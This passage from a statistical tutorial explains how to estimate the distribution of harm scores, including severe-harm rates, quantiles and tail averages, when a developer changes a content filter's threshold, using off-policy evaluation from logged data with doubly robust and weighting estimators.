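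Missing overlap does not show up in these figures, because an action that the old policy never took leaves no record and therefore has no weight. In the worked example, the filter changes the largest weight and the effective sample size by about 1% or less. The average weight is a partial exception because its expected value is 1 − u, but with 100,000 records its standard error is about 0.001, larger than the shortfall of 0.0006. Detecting the gap this way would take about a million records.

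To find unmatched contexts, the analyst has to examine the policies themselves. For each logged request, the analyst lists every action that the new policy may take and the old one could not, then adds up the new policy's probabilities of those actions. The average of these sums over all logged requests estimates u. In the example, 100,000 records are enough to estimate u to within about 10%, and the analyst can then read the requests whose sum is above zero.

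Free-text requests almost never repeat, so matching them word for word wouldn't work. But if the old rule depended only on a filter score, overlap depends only on that score. Rules that depend on more information are harder to match. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) describes a general tradeoff in which adjusting for more variables can better rule out unrecorded causes but makes overlap harder to satisfy.

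### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to let a small random share of the newly permitted requests through the old threshold before the policy changes. Suppose the developer gives full answers to a random 5% of the filtered borderline requests. A million requests contain 1,000 filtered borderline ones, so 50 get a full answer. If none of the 50 answers scores 100, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of such answers would score 100. The upper bound on what the uncovered interactions could add to the probability of a score of 100 then falls from 60 to about 3.5 per 100,000. The test involves giving 50 answers of unknown danger, compared with the 600 that the new policy would give over the same million requests.

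Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out where the random choices should go. Choosing uniformly among all actions is the safest design only when the analyst knows nothing about the target policy or the outcomes. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a logging policy that concentrated on ten promising ones were as informative as 100,000 records from uniform choice. If the target policy and the outcome probabilities μ(a, x) are known, the best logging probability for a yes-or-no outcome is proportional to

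$$\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{\mu(a,x)}.$$

Douglas and colleagues study recommendations, where the outcome is a success, so their best logging policy also produces more successes than the target policy. When the outcome is harm, the best logging policy causes more harm than the target policy. In the worked example, a system following the formula to measure scores of 100 would answer about 83% of borderline requests fully, compared with 60% under the new policy. Severe harm on these requests would be about 30% more frequent than if the developer had launched the new policy. A developer should therefore use the formula to see which actions are informative, and cap the amount of exploration separately.

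Logs from other sources can sometimes fill gaps in coverage without new exposure. Chandak and colleagues note that an analyst can pool logs from several old policies if together they cover the new one, but this requires the complete action probabilities of every old policy. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses data from other domains when the logging policy made no random choices or the new policy has new actions. A filter vendor might use logs from customers with looser settings, though those customers' users may differ in ways that affect harm. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) makes up for the lack of randomness in the logging policy by using the randomness in users' clicks on a ranked list, but a refusal rule has no such clicks to use.

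Another option is to describe actions more coarsely. A new system may word its answers in ways that the old one never did, although both answer and both refuse. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, explain the method, which computes the weights from a summary of the action. The old policy then only needs to have produced every kind of action, which is a weaker condition than full overlap. In exchange, the summary must capture everything about the action that affects the outcome. Their doubly robust version can do without this assumption if the outcome model is exactly right. (Whole generated texts raise further problems, which come later.)

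This can fail in the worked example, where full and cautious responses are both answers. If the developer records only "answered" or "refused", the logs no longer distinguish full from cautious responses, which is the difference the developer wants to evaluate. Both policies answer every request, so all weights equal 1 and the estimated probability of a score of 100 stays at 2.8 per 100,000 instead of rising to 6.4. A coarse description also doesn't help with a filter that never allowed any answer, because the logs then contain no "answered" cases.

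The developer can also evaluate a restricted version of the new policy, described by Sachdeva and colleagues, that drops all uncovered actions and redistributes their probability among the covered ones. In the example, this policy would follow the new rule on 99% of borderline requests and keep giving cautious answers to the rest. The logs cover it completely, and the developer can launch it while studying the remaining 1% separately. However, the old policy's rules must stay in operation because they determine which actions the system must avoid. The estimate also applies only to this restricted policy.

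If the developer wants an answer about the full change without new data, an assumption has to replace the missing records. Khan and colleagues assume that expected outcomes change gradually: between two contexts, the expected outcome of the same action differs by at most L times the distance between them. For the probability q(x′) that a given action leads to severe harm, each covered context x′ then limits the corresponding probability in an uncovered context x:

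$$q(x)\ \le\ \min_{x'\ \text{covered}}\big\{q(x')+L\,d(x,x')\big\}.$$

A matching formula gives the lower limit. They tested the method on visits to Yahoo's front page, where a threshold determined which users could see only a selected set of articles. They used logs from one threshold to estimate click rates under looser ones, and those logs left between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits uncovered. An outcome model alone overestimated the click rates. With L = 1, the ranges were 74% to 92% narrower than ranges based only on the fact that a click rate lies between 0 and 1.

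L is hard to choose. The steepest change within the covered data gives a minimum, but outcomes may change faster outside that data. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the decision and asking how strong an assumption it needs. Suppose the developer will accept a score of 100 on at most 10 of every 100,000 requests. Covered interactions account for 6.3 of those 10, which leaves about 3.7 for the 60 requests per 100,000 that are uncovered. The new policy stays within the limit unless more than about 6% of the uncovered full answers score 100, which is 60 times the rate for other borderline requests.

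Whether a 60-fold increase is plausible depends on why the threshold was there. The smoothness assumption is easiest to defend for requests just past the threshold, and hardest for those the filter rated far more dangerous than anything it let through. The bounds also depend on the choice of distance. Khan and colleagues warn that they become loose in a space with very many dimensions, because most points are far apart. Numerical representations of text usually have hundreds of dimensions or more.

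They also consider assuming only that the expected outcome never falls as a risk score rises. Here the uncovered requests have higher risk scores than the covered ones, so this assumption implies only that they are at least as dangerous, which gives no useful upper limit.

### Marginal-ratio weights

Under weak overlap, an analyst can reduce the noise by weighting outcomes instead of actions. Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues (2023), in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, replace each record's weight with the average weight of all records that have the same outcome:

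$$w(y)=\mathbb{E}_\beta[w\mid Y=y]=\frac{p_\pi(y)}{p_\beta(y)}.$$

Here p_π(y) and p_β(y) are the probabilities (or densities) of outcome y under the two policies. If the choice of action has no effect on harm, w(y) is 1 for every y, however different the policies are. The ordinary weights would still vary and add noise for no benefit. When both sets of weights are known exactly, the new estimator never has a higher variance than ordinary weighting, but it can have a higher variance than the doubly robust estimator.

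The gain is small for the worst harm in the worked example. If the analyst knew w(100), which is about 2.3, the relative standard error with 100,000 records would fall from 67% to 60%. But the analyst must estimate w(100), and the log should contain only about three records with a score of 100. Averaging their weights and applying the average to the same records gives exactly the plain weighted estimate. Taufiq and colleagues instead fit w(y) by regression on separate data. This can help when similar scores have similar weights, but it makes the estimate for the worst harm depend on milder cases.

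Marginal-ratio weights cannot correct for missing overlap, and Taufiq and colleagues assume overlap. The ratio p_π(y)/p_β(y) may be finite even when some actions are uncovered, because the old policy can produce the same harm score through other actions. But the analyst must calculate the ratio from logged weights, and the logs contain none for uncovered actions. The average weight at score y is therefore only the covered part of p_π(y), divided by p_β(y), and the resulting exceedance probability converges to S_cov(y), as it does with plain weighting.

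## Estimating the whole distribution with a doubly robust estimator

If the logs cover the new policy, the doubly robust formula for mean harm can estimate the policy's whole harm distribution with one change. The analyst picks a level t and replaces the harm score Y with 1{Y ≥ t}, which is 1 if the score is at least t and 0 otherwise. The formula then estimates the exceedance probability S_π(t), and repeating the calculation for every t gives the whole curve.

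Huang and colleagues introduced this estimator in 2021. They wrote it for the cumulative distribution function, or CDF, which is the probability F_π(t) of a score of at most t:

$$\hat F_{\mathrm{DR}}(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat G(t;x_i,a)+w_i\big(\mathbf 1\{Y_i\le t\}-\hat G(t;x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here Ĝ(t; x, a) is the outcome model's predicted probability of a score of at most t, given context and action. For harm it is more convenient to work with exceedance. If ŝ(t; x, a) is the predicted probability of a score of at least t, the estimator becomes

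$$\hat S_{\mathrm{DR}}(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat s(t;x_i,a)+w_i\big(\mathbf 1\{Y_i\ge t\}-\hat s(t;x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The proof that this is unbiased is short. Suppose that the action probabilities are known and that the analyst fitted ŝ to other records. Averaging the subtracted term over the old policy's choices in context x gives

$$\mathbb E_\beta[w\,\hat s(t;x,A)\mid x]=\sum_a\beta(a\mid x)\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\beta(a\mid x)}\hat s(t;x,a)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\hat s(t;x,a).$$

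This equals the model's prediction at the start of the formula, so the two cancel even if the model is inaccurate. Only the weighted yes-or-no variable remains. Its average is S_π(t) for the same reason that the weighted harm score averages to the new policy's mean harm.

Double robustness holds separately for each harm level t. If the outcome model predicts mild harm well but severe harm badly, it protects the estimate against wrong action probabilities at t = 1 but not at t = 100.

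### What the outcome model does to the variance

With plain weighting, the variance at each level has three parts. The formula below is the one that Huang and colleagues derive, rewritten for exceedance, with s for the true probability of reaching level t given context and action:

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat S_{\mathrm{IPW}}(t)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_\beta\big[w^2 s(1-s)\big]}_{\text{chance in the outcome}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\Big(\sum_a\pi s\Big)}_{\text{mix of contexts}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\beta(w s\mid x)\big]}_{\text{chance in the action}}.$$

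For the doubly robust estimator, only the part due to chance in the action changes:

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat S_{\mathrm{DR}}(t)\big]=\mathbb E_\beta\big[w^2 s(1-s)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_x\Big(\sum_a\pi s\Big)+\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\beta\big(w(s-\hat s)\mid x\big)\big].$$

Chance in the action adds noise because the old policy could have chosen differently on the same request, which would have given the record a different weight and a different probability of harm. A perfect model removes this noise, but a poor one can increase it if its error, s − ŝ, is large compared with s. When harm is rare, s is tiny, and a model that predicts 2% when the true probability is 0.1% has an error 19 times as large as s. No model reduces the noise from chance in the outcome, which is the larger part when harm is rare.

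### The procedure

1. Take the old policy's action probabilities from the log, or estimate them if the system did not store them, and calculate the weights.
2. Choose the levels. The scale of 0, 1, 10 and 100 needs only three, because every score reaches 0.
3. Fit a model of the conditional distribution of harm. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each action and each level. Separate models can contradict each other, for instance by giving a request a higher probability of reaching 10 than of reaching 1. A single model for ordered categories avoids this.
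4. Cross-fit, so that no record's correction uses a model fitted to that record.
5. Calculate the estimate at every level.
6. Repair the curve if it is not a possible distribution.

Ten invented log records illustrate the arithmetic. All are borderline requests, of which the old policy answered three fully and seven cautiously. The weights are 3 for a full answer and 0.5 for a cautious one, as in the worked example, but harm is far more common here so that ten records are enough. The outcome model, fitted to other data, predicts that a full answer reaches harm levels 1, 10 and 100 with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. For a cautious answer, the probabilities are 0.2, 0 and 0. The new policy answers 60% of these requests fully, so the model's prediction for it at level 1 is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. At levels 10 and 100, the predictions are 0.12 and 0.06.

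Each record contributes this prediction plus its weighted error. For example, the full answer that scored 10 contributes 0.12 + 3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.52 at level 10.

| Records | Action | Weight | Score | Contribution at level 1 | At level 10 | At level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full | 3 | 0 | −1.36 | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| 1 | Full | 3 | 10 | 1.64 | 2.52 | −0.24 |
| 1 | Cautious | 0.5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
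| 6 | Cautious | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Average of all 10 | | | | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

### Repairing the curve

These three estimates cannot all be probabilities from one distribution. The estimate for a score of 100 is negative, and a score of at least 10 appears more likely than a score of at least 1.

With plain weighting, the exceedance curve never goes below zero or rises with the level t, because the estimator adds up positive amounts and raising t can only remove some of them. The curve can still exceed 1 at low levels if the weights average more than 1. The doubly robust estimator also subtracts the weighted predictions, which match the model's prediction for the new policy only on average. In this log the old policy gave three full answers where two were expected, so the subtraction was too large. This lowered the estimate by 0.17 at level 1, where the predictions are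 highest, but by only 0.06 at level 10.

Clipping sets negative estimates to 0 and estimates above 1 to 1. Since the truth lies between 0 and 1, this can only reduce the error. For estimates in the wrong order there are several remedies, which give different answers here:

| Repair, followed by clipping | Score at least 1 | Score at least 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before clipping | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0 |
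| Running maximum of the CDF | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Running maximum of exceedance, from the top down | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Rearrangement | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues take the running maximum of the estimated CDF, starting from the lowest score, so that it never decreases. The drawback for harm scores is that, apart from clipping, this can only raise the CDF and therefore only lower the estimated probability of severe harm. Taking the running minimum down from the highest score has the opposite bias, which a cautious developer may prefer.

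Isotonic regression finds the correctly ordered curve with the smallest squared distance from the raw one. The usual algorithm averages neighboring estimates that are in the wrong order until every pair is in order, which here replaces both 0.18 and 0.24 with 0.21. Westling, van der Laan and Carone (2018), in *Correcting an estimator of a multivariate monotone function with isotonic regression*, prove that this correction does not increase the largest error across the chosen levels in any sample. Correcting both edges of a confidence band in the same way produces a band that contains the true curve whenever the original did and is no wider on average.

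Rearrangement sorts the estimates. According to *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (2008), sorting and isotonic regression both improve on the original estimated curve. Sorting does better than isotonic regression when the true curve is steep and worse when it is flat.

The guarantee about the largest error is of little use at the severe end of a harm scale, because the largest error usually occurs at a common level of harm, where the probabilities are larger. A repair could halve the estimated probability of a score of 100 without affecting the largest error. An analyst who cares about one severe level should therefore report the repaired curve together with the raw estimate for that level, which is unbiased if the action probabilities are known.

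Huang and colleagues also suggest repairing each record's contributions before averaging them, which may add bias but reduce variance. They leave open which method is best.

### Why to estimate exceedance directly

Plain weighting gives two estimates of the probability that harm reaches a given level. The direct estimate is the total weight of the records that reached the level, divided by the number of records. The indirect estimate is one minus the same calculation for the records that did not reach it. In the ten-record log, only one record reached level 10, and its weight is 3, so the direct estimate is 3/10 = 0.30. The weights of the other nine records add up to 9.5, so the indirect estimate is 1 − 9.5/10 = 0.05.

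The two disagree because the weights in this log average 1.25 instead of 1. As Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, point out, the weighted CDF and the weighted exceedance add up to the average weight. The indirect estimate therefore includes the random variation in the weights of all the harmless records. In the original worked example, with 100,000 logged requests, the standard errors are as follows, all per 100,000 requests:

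| Level | True value under the new policy | Standard error, direct | Standard error, one minus the CDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 950 | 38 | 102 |
| At least 10 | 137 | 19 | 100 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 100 |

The indirect estimate has a standard error of about 100 at every level, which is nearly 16 times the true probability of a score of 100. An analyst would need about 550 times as many records to match the direct estimate at that level.

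Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, derive this difference in general. Weighting exceedances gives low variance in the upper tail, and weighting the CDF gives low variance in the lower tail. They also tested both in a simulated grid world where an agent must walk past a costly cliff. The direct exceedance estimate was far better for the mean cost and for the average of the worst outcomes, while the CDF estimate was better for the average of the best ones. A combined estimator, which at each level uses whichever of the two has the lower estimated variance, was never worse than either.

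Bourigault and Bourigault show that better processing cannot always make up for the lost information. They consider a developer who is choosing among several candidate policies and wants to certify, with a stated confidence, that at least a share p of requests stay within a cost limit. If the stored data contain only the weights of the records within the limit, every failure appears as a zero, whichever action caused it. On a family of simple problems, every method that uses only those data then needs more records, by a factor on the order of p/(1 − p), which is 99 for p = 0.99 and 9,999 for p = 0.9999.

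The remedy requires no new outcomes. For each candidate policy, the developer also stores the sum of all the weights and the sum of their squares. The analyst can subtract the corresponding sums for the records within the limit to get the sums for the failures, then use these to calculate the direct estimate and its variance. On RouterBench, a benchmark for rules that decide which language model answers a request, the remedy changed which rule the procedure selected from the same log.

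The doubly robust estimator makes the choice unnecessary, provided that both versions use the same outcome model. If the predicted probabilities of reaching t and of staying below it add up to one, then so do the two estimates, because the weights cancel:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[1+w_i(1-1)\big]=1.$$

In the ten-record log, both methods give an estimate of 0.24 for level 10. The doubly robust CDF reduces to direct weighting of exceedances when the outcome model predicts that no request will reach t, which is almost right for rare harm. In the worked example, a perfect outcome model would reduce the standard error of the weighted CDF at level 1 from 102 to 38 per 100,000, but weighting exceedances directly achieves practically the same reduction without a model. Comparing the doubly robust estimator only with a weighted CDF can therefore exaggerate how much the model contributes in the upper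 tail.

### Experiments with classification data

To test their estimator, Huang and colleagues turned classification datasets into logs of decisions, a design that Dudík, Langford and Li had used for mean rewards. Each example's features were the context, the possible labels were the actions, and the reward was 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. The target policy chose labels with a trained classifier's probabilities. In the main experiments, the logging policy followed the target policy 10% of the time and otherwise picked a label at random. The logging policy therefore gave every label at least a tenth of the target policy's probability, so no weight could exceed 10.

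On the PageBlocks dataset, where the outcome model fitted fairly well, the doubly robust estimator had the lowest error at every sample size. It needed about a tenth as many records as weighting to reach the same error. On OptDigits, a dataset of handwritten digits, the model fitted poorly with few records, and the doubly robust estimator did worse than weighting. It overtook weighting as the log grew and the model improved. Its estimates of the mean, the variance and the average of the worst half of outcomes showed the expected gain in precision beyond about 1,000 records.

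These results provide little evidence about how well the estimator works for severe harm. The rewards were only 0 or 1, so the probability of a wrong label determined the whole distribution, and the experiments did not test whether the estimator works with several levels of harm. Both outcomes were also common, as in the earlier classification tests, whereas a log of 100,000 requests with only three scores of 100 provides little data for fitting ŝ(100; x, a). At the severe levels, the analyst should compare the doubly robust estimate with the direct weighted one and investigate any large difference.

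### Embedding the distribution with a kernel

Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton (2025), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings*, represent the distribution in a different way. They start from a kernel, a function k(y, y′) that measures how similar two outcomes are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical outcomes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The embedding of a policy's outcome distribution is the function

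$$\chi_\pi(\cdot)=\mathbb E\big[k(Y_\pi,\cdot)\big],$$

whose value at any point y′ is the average similarity between y′ and the policy's outcomes. With a suitable kernel, called characteristic, two distributions have the same embedding only if they are identical.

The exceedance curve is also an average of a function of the outcome, so the doubly robust formula carries over with k(Y, ·) in place of 1{Y ≥ t}. Let μ̂(x, a) be a model's prediction of the embedding given context and action. The estimator is then

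$$\hat\chi_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a)+w_i\big(k(Y_i,\cdot)-\hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The main advantage is that outcomes don't need to be ordered. An exceedance curve requires a single score that runs from better to worse, whereas kernels can also be defined on images, sequences and graphs.

Zenati and colleagues find that, under their smoothness assumptions, the error of the model-only estimate of the embedding shrinks at best in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many records. The doubly robust error can shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many. This requires the product of the errors in the outcome model and the estimated action probabilities to shrink at least that fast, which happens, for example, when each error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4).

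The embedding also gives a test of whether two policies have the same outcome distribution. The analyst splits the log in half, fits the models separately on each half, and calculates every record's contribution to the difference between the two embeddings. The average inner product between contributions from different halves estimates the squared distance between the embeddings, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. Dividing this average by its standard error gives a statistic that approximately follows a standard normal distribution when the outcome distributions are the same. A value above about 1.64 is evidence of a difference at the 5% level.

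In simulations with a few hundred records, Zenati and colleagues compared this test with a weighted kernel test and with a test of means alone. The target policies differed in mean, shape, or both. The doubly robust test detected the difference most often in all three cases. It took less than 0.03 seconds on average for 400 records, while the others took more than four seconds because they recalculate their statistic on thousands of reshuffled datasets. When the policies were identical, the statistic matched the theory's prediction only if the analyst split the log.

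They also used the embeddings to generate artificial outcomes resembling those of the target policy. With one logging policy, the outcomes from the doubly robust embedding were closer to the truth than those from the model-only embedding in both settings tested, though the margins of error overlapped. For rare harm, such samples would have to be very large, because a score with a probability of 0.000064 should appear only about once in 16,000 outcomes.

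All the simulated differences affected a large share of outcomes, and the test is less suited to a small change in the tail. The theory requires a bounded kernel, which limits how much any single outcome can affect the embedding. With a Gaussian kernel, moving a share ε of outcomes from one score to another changes the embedding by at most √2 ε, whether the scores move from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. If the kernel in the worked example is narrow enough to treat the four scores as completely different, the rise in scores of 100 accounts for only about 0.1% of the squared distance between the old and new distributions. Almost all the distance comes from harm moving from 1 to 10. Finding a difference therefore does not show whether severe harm has changed, and severe harm may have doubled even when the test finds no difference.

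Harm data also make it harder to choose the kernel's width. In the simulations, the width was the median distance between pairs of outcomes, a common rule of thumb. When 99% of harm scores are zero, most pairs are identical, so the median distance is zero and the analyst has to choose the width another way. A linear kernel would take severity into account, but the test would then compare only the means. To find out whether severe harm has changed, the developer can instead test the difference in exceedance probability at a level fixed in advance.

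## Computing quantiles and tail averages, with error bounds

An analyst can estimate a quantile or a tail average from logs in two ways. The plug-in method estimates the exceedance curve with the estimator from the previous section, then calculates the quantile or tail average from that curve. The direct method solves a doubly robust equation for the quantile or tail average itself.

### Reading the figure from the estimated curve

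The worst 0.1% of requests in the worked example are 100 out of every 100,000. Under the new policy, 6.4 of them score 100 and the other 93.6 score 10, which gives an average of 15.8. Under the old policy, 2.8 score 100, 62.2 score 10 and 35 score 1, which gives 9.4. The formula for the tail average reaches the same figures from the exceedance curve. With α = 0.001 and scores of 0, 1, 10 and 100, it becomes

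$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=1\cdot\min\Big\{\frac{S(1)}{\alpha},1\Big\}+9\cdot\min\Big\{\frac{S(10)}{\alpha},1\Big\}+90\cdot\min\Big\{\frac{S(100)}{\alpha},1\Big\},$$

where 1, 9 and 90 are the gaps between neighboring scores. The new policy gives 1 + 9 + 90 × 0.064 = 15.8, and the old one gives 1 + 9 × 0.65 + 90 × 0.028 = 9.4. With real logs, the analyst puts the estimated and repaired curve in place of S.

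Formulas that assume a continuous score can give the wrong tail average when outcomes tie at the quantile, because they add up all outcomes at or beyond the quantile and divide by α. In the example, they would give 17.9 for the old policy and 19.5 for the new one, an increase of 9%, when the true increase is 68%. Chandak and colleagues give the continuous version in their main text and a version that handles ties in an appendix.

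The plug-in tail average can be biased even when the estimated curve is unbiased. The formula caps each term at 1, so a large overestimate of S(100) raises the tail average by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. In the example, this hardly matters for the worst 0.1%, but for the worst 0.01%, plain weighting with 100,000 records would give about 62 on average, when the true value is 67.6.

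### Solving for the figure directly

Setting the doubly robust estimate of the cumulative distribution equal to τ gives an equation for the τ-quantile, θ:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat G(\theta;x_i,a)+w_i\big(\mathbf 1\{Y_i\le\theta\}-\hat G(\theta;x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]=\tau.$$

For the tail average, the analyst starts from the minimisation formula and replaces the expected excess over t with a doubly robust estimate. Let ĥ(t; x, a) be a model's prediction of max(Y − t, 0), the amount by which the score exceeds t. Then

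$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat h(t;x_i,a)+w_i\big(\max(Y_i-t,0)-\hat h(t;x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

In practice, the analyst can estimate the (1 − α)-quantile first and use it as t.

Both equations need an outcome model that depends on the value being estimated. To estimate mean harm, the analyst fits one model of the expected score. To estimate a quantile θ, the analyst needs the probability that each request's score is at or below θ, but θ is still unknown, so the analyst doesn't know which yes-or-no outcome to train a classifier on. Modelling the whole conditional distribution would solve this but is much harder than training one classifier.

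Kallus, Mao and Uehara (2019), in *Localized Debiased Machine Learning*, avoid it with a rough first estimate:

1. Split the log into several parts, for example five, and set one aside.
2. On two of the other parts, estimate the quantile by weighting alone. Call the result θ₀.
3. On the remaining two, train a classifier to predict whether a score is at most θ₀.
4. On the part set aside, solve the equation for θ, but keep the model fixed at Ĝ(θ₀; x, a).
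5. Rotate the parts and average the results.

This works because a classifier for a slightly wrong threshold is an inaccurate outcome model, which adds some noise but no bias when the weights are right. When the analyst also has to estimate the action probabilities, the theory of Kallus and colleagues requires the error in those probabilities, multiplied by the combined error of the classifier and the first estimate, to shrink faster than 1/√n.

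But the shortcut weakens double robustness. If the action probabilities are wrong, weighting gives a wrong θ₀, and even a perfect classifier for that threshold does not guarantee the right quantile. Kallus and colleagues mention the alternative of estimating θ₀ from a model of the whole distribution. This would restore double robustness, but it requires solving the harder learning problem that the shortcut avoids.

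They tested the method on the 66.7% quantile of a simulated outcome with 20 explanatory variables, using random forests and between 100 and 25,600 records. Its errors were clearly lower than those of weighting and of two methods that model the whole distribution. Its 95% confidence intervals also had good coverage, while the other methods were too biased for their intervals to be reliable. A third of the outcomes lie above this quantile, so the results don't establish how the method performs at the 99.9% quantile.

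*Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses localization to estimate a pricing policy's revenue under the worst plausible change in the market. Its outcome models also depend on an unknown number, and starting from a first guess at that number means fitting the models only three times. Localization is unnecessary for a harm scale with four levels, because three classifiers already describe the whole distribution. It becomes useful when the score, such as money lost, can take many values.

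### Why quantiles are hard to pin down

The precision of a quantile depends on how many scores lie near it. If f(θ) is the density of harm scores at the quantile, then in large samples

$$\text{standard error of }\hat\theta\approx\frac{\text{standard error of }\hat F(\theta)}{f(\theta)}.$$

Suppose the estimated share of requests above the quantile has a standard error of 20 per 100,000. The estimated quantile then has a standard error of 2 points if 10 requests per 100,000 fall within each one-point band of scores around it, and 20 points if only 1 per 100,000 does. Extreme quantiles usually lie where scores are sparse, and the analyst must also estimate the density there to calculate the standard error.

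Kallus and colleagues' study of 401(k) plans, a type of US retirement account, shows the effect on real data. They estimated how eligibility for a plan changes the quartiles of households' net financial assets. With one of their regression methods, the estimated effect was $945 at the lower quartile, with a standard error of $137, and $14,491 at the upper quartile, with a standard error of $948. The standard error is probably larger at the upper quartile because wealth is spread much more thinly there.

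Scores on a coarse severity scale have no density, so this theory does not apply. The quantile can only jump from one level to another. Under the new policy in the worked example, 0.137% of requests score at least 10, so the 99.85% quantile is 1. But with 100,000 records, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 0.019 percentage points, so in about a quarter of such logs it would exceed 0.15% and the estimated quantile would be 10.

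A tail average avoids this problem because its standard error does not involve the density. When scores are continuous, the minimisation formula is flat near its minimum, so a small error in the quantile has almost no effect on the result. A large error in t can only make the formula's true value too high. In the example, using t = 1 instead of 10 for the new policy's worst 0.1% gives 19.1 instead of 15.8.

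### A quantile estimator for several steps

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Off-Policy Evaluation via Deep Conditional Generative Learning*, extend direct estimation to sequences of decisions. They find the quantile by minimising a loss,

$$\rho_\tau(u)=u\,(\tau-\mathbf 1\{u<0\}),\qquad u=Y-\theta.$$

For the 90% quantile, an outcome one point above θ costs 0.9 and an outcome one point below costs 0.1. The average cost is therefore lowest when 90% of outcomes are below θ. With two steps, step weights w₁ and w₂, and Y as the total over both steps, each record contributes

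$$w_1w_2\,\rho_\tau(Y-\theta)+(1-w_1)\,\hat L_1(\theta)+w_1(1-w_2)\,\hat L_2(\theta).$$

Here L̂₁ is the predicted loss if the target policy makes both decisions, and L̂₂ is the predicted loss if it makes only the second, given what happened in the first step. A record is therefore still useful if the logging policy followed the target policy in the first step but not the second. This form of the estimator is doubly robust for target policies that always choose the same action in a given situation. For a randomized target policy, the correction has to use the model's prediction for the logged action, as in the earlier formulas.

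Xu and colleagues model the whole conditional distribution instead of localizing. Their neural network outputs a mixture of bell curves, from which they draw 50 artificial outcomes for each logged situation and action. They can use the same draws to calculate the predicted loss for any θ. A mixture of bell curves is an awkward fit for harm scores that are zero 99% of the time, and their theory also requires a positive density at the quantile.

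Over 500 simulated datasets, their 95% confidence intervals had close to the intended coverage at almost all the quantiles tested. They also applied the method to an advertising experiment on a short-video platform with three groups of 180,000 users. They drew 1,000 samples, each containing 1% of the users, estimated the results of four personalised policies, and compared the estimates with a later online test. The intervals for the three quartiles contained the true value in 91.1% to 96.1% of the samples.

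Xu and colleagues also estimate the mean by averaging many estimated quantiles, which makes it less sensitive to extreme outcomes. In simulations with 2,500 records and the most heavy-tailed noise, this estimate had a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.595 for the usual doubly robust mean. On the advertising data, they averaged the quantiles from 0.1% to 99.9%. The resulting estimate had a lower overall error than the usual doubly robust mean for three of the four policies, but it was too low on average for all four.

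That estimator is a poor choice for severe harm because it gains stability by giving little or no weight to the most extreme outcomes. In the worked example, the same 999 quantiles of the true distributions include no score of 100. They average 0.018 for the new policy and 0.009 for the old one, while the true means are 0.0276 and 0.0179.

### From an error in the distribution to an error in the risk

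Huang and colleagues give a general way to turn an error bound for the distribution into one for a risk measure. They call a risk measure ρ Lipschitz if some fixed number L satisfies

$$|\rho(\hat F)-\rho(F)|\le L\,\sup_t|\hat F(t)-F(t)|$$

for every pair of distributions. The supremum is the largest gap between the two curves at any score. For scores between 0 and D, the multiple L is D for the mean, 3D² for the variance and D/α for the average of the worst α. Quantiles have no such multiple.

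The tail average is the area under the curve min{S(y)/α, 1} over an interval of width D. If every exceedance probability S(y) is off by at most ε, the curve's height is off by at most ε/α, so the tail average is off by at most Dε/α.

On the 0-to-100 scale, the multiple is 100 for the mean and 100,000 for the average of the worst 0.1%. An error of 0.0001 in the distribution could change the mean by at most 0.01 points but the tail average by as much as 10 points. The bound is also pessimistic, because it applies the largest error to the whole range of scores. In the worked example, with 100,000 records, the standard errors of the directly weighted exceedance probabilities are 38 per 100,000 at level 1 and 4.3 per 100,000 at level 100. The larger error gives a bound of 38 points, but the actual standard error of the tail average is about 3.9 points, almost all of it from level 100. Level 1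 has practically no influence because its term is already at the cap.

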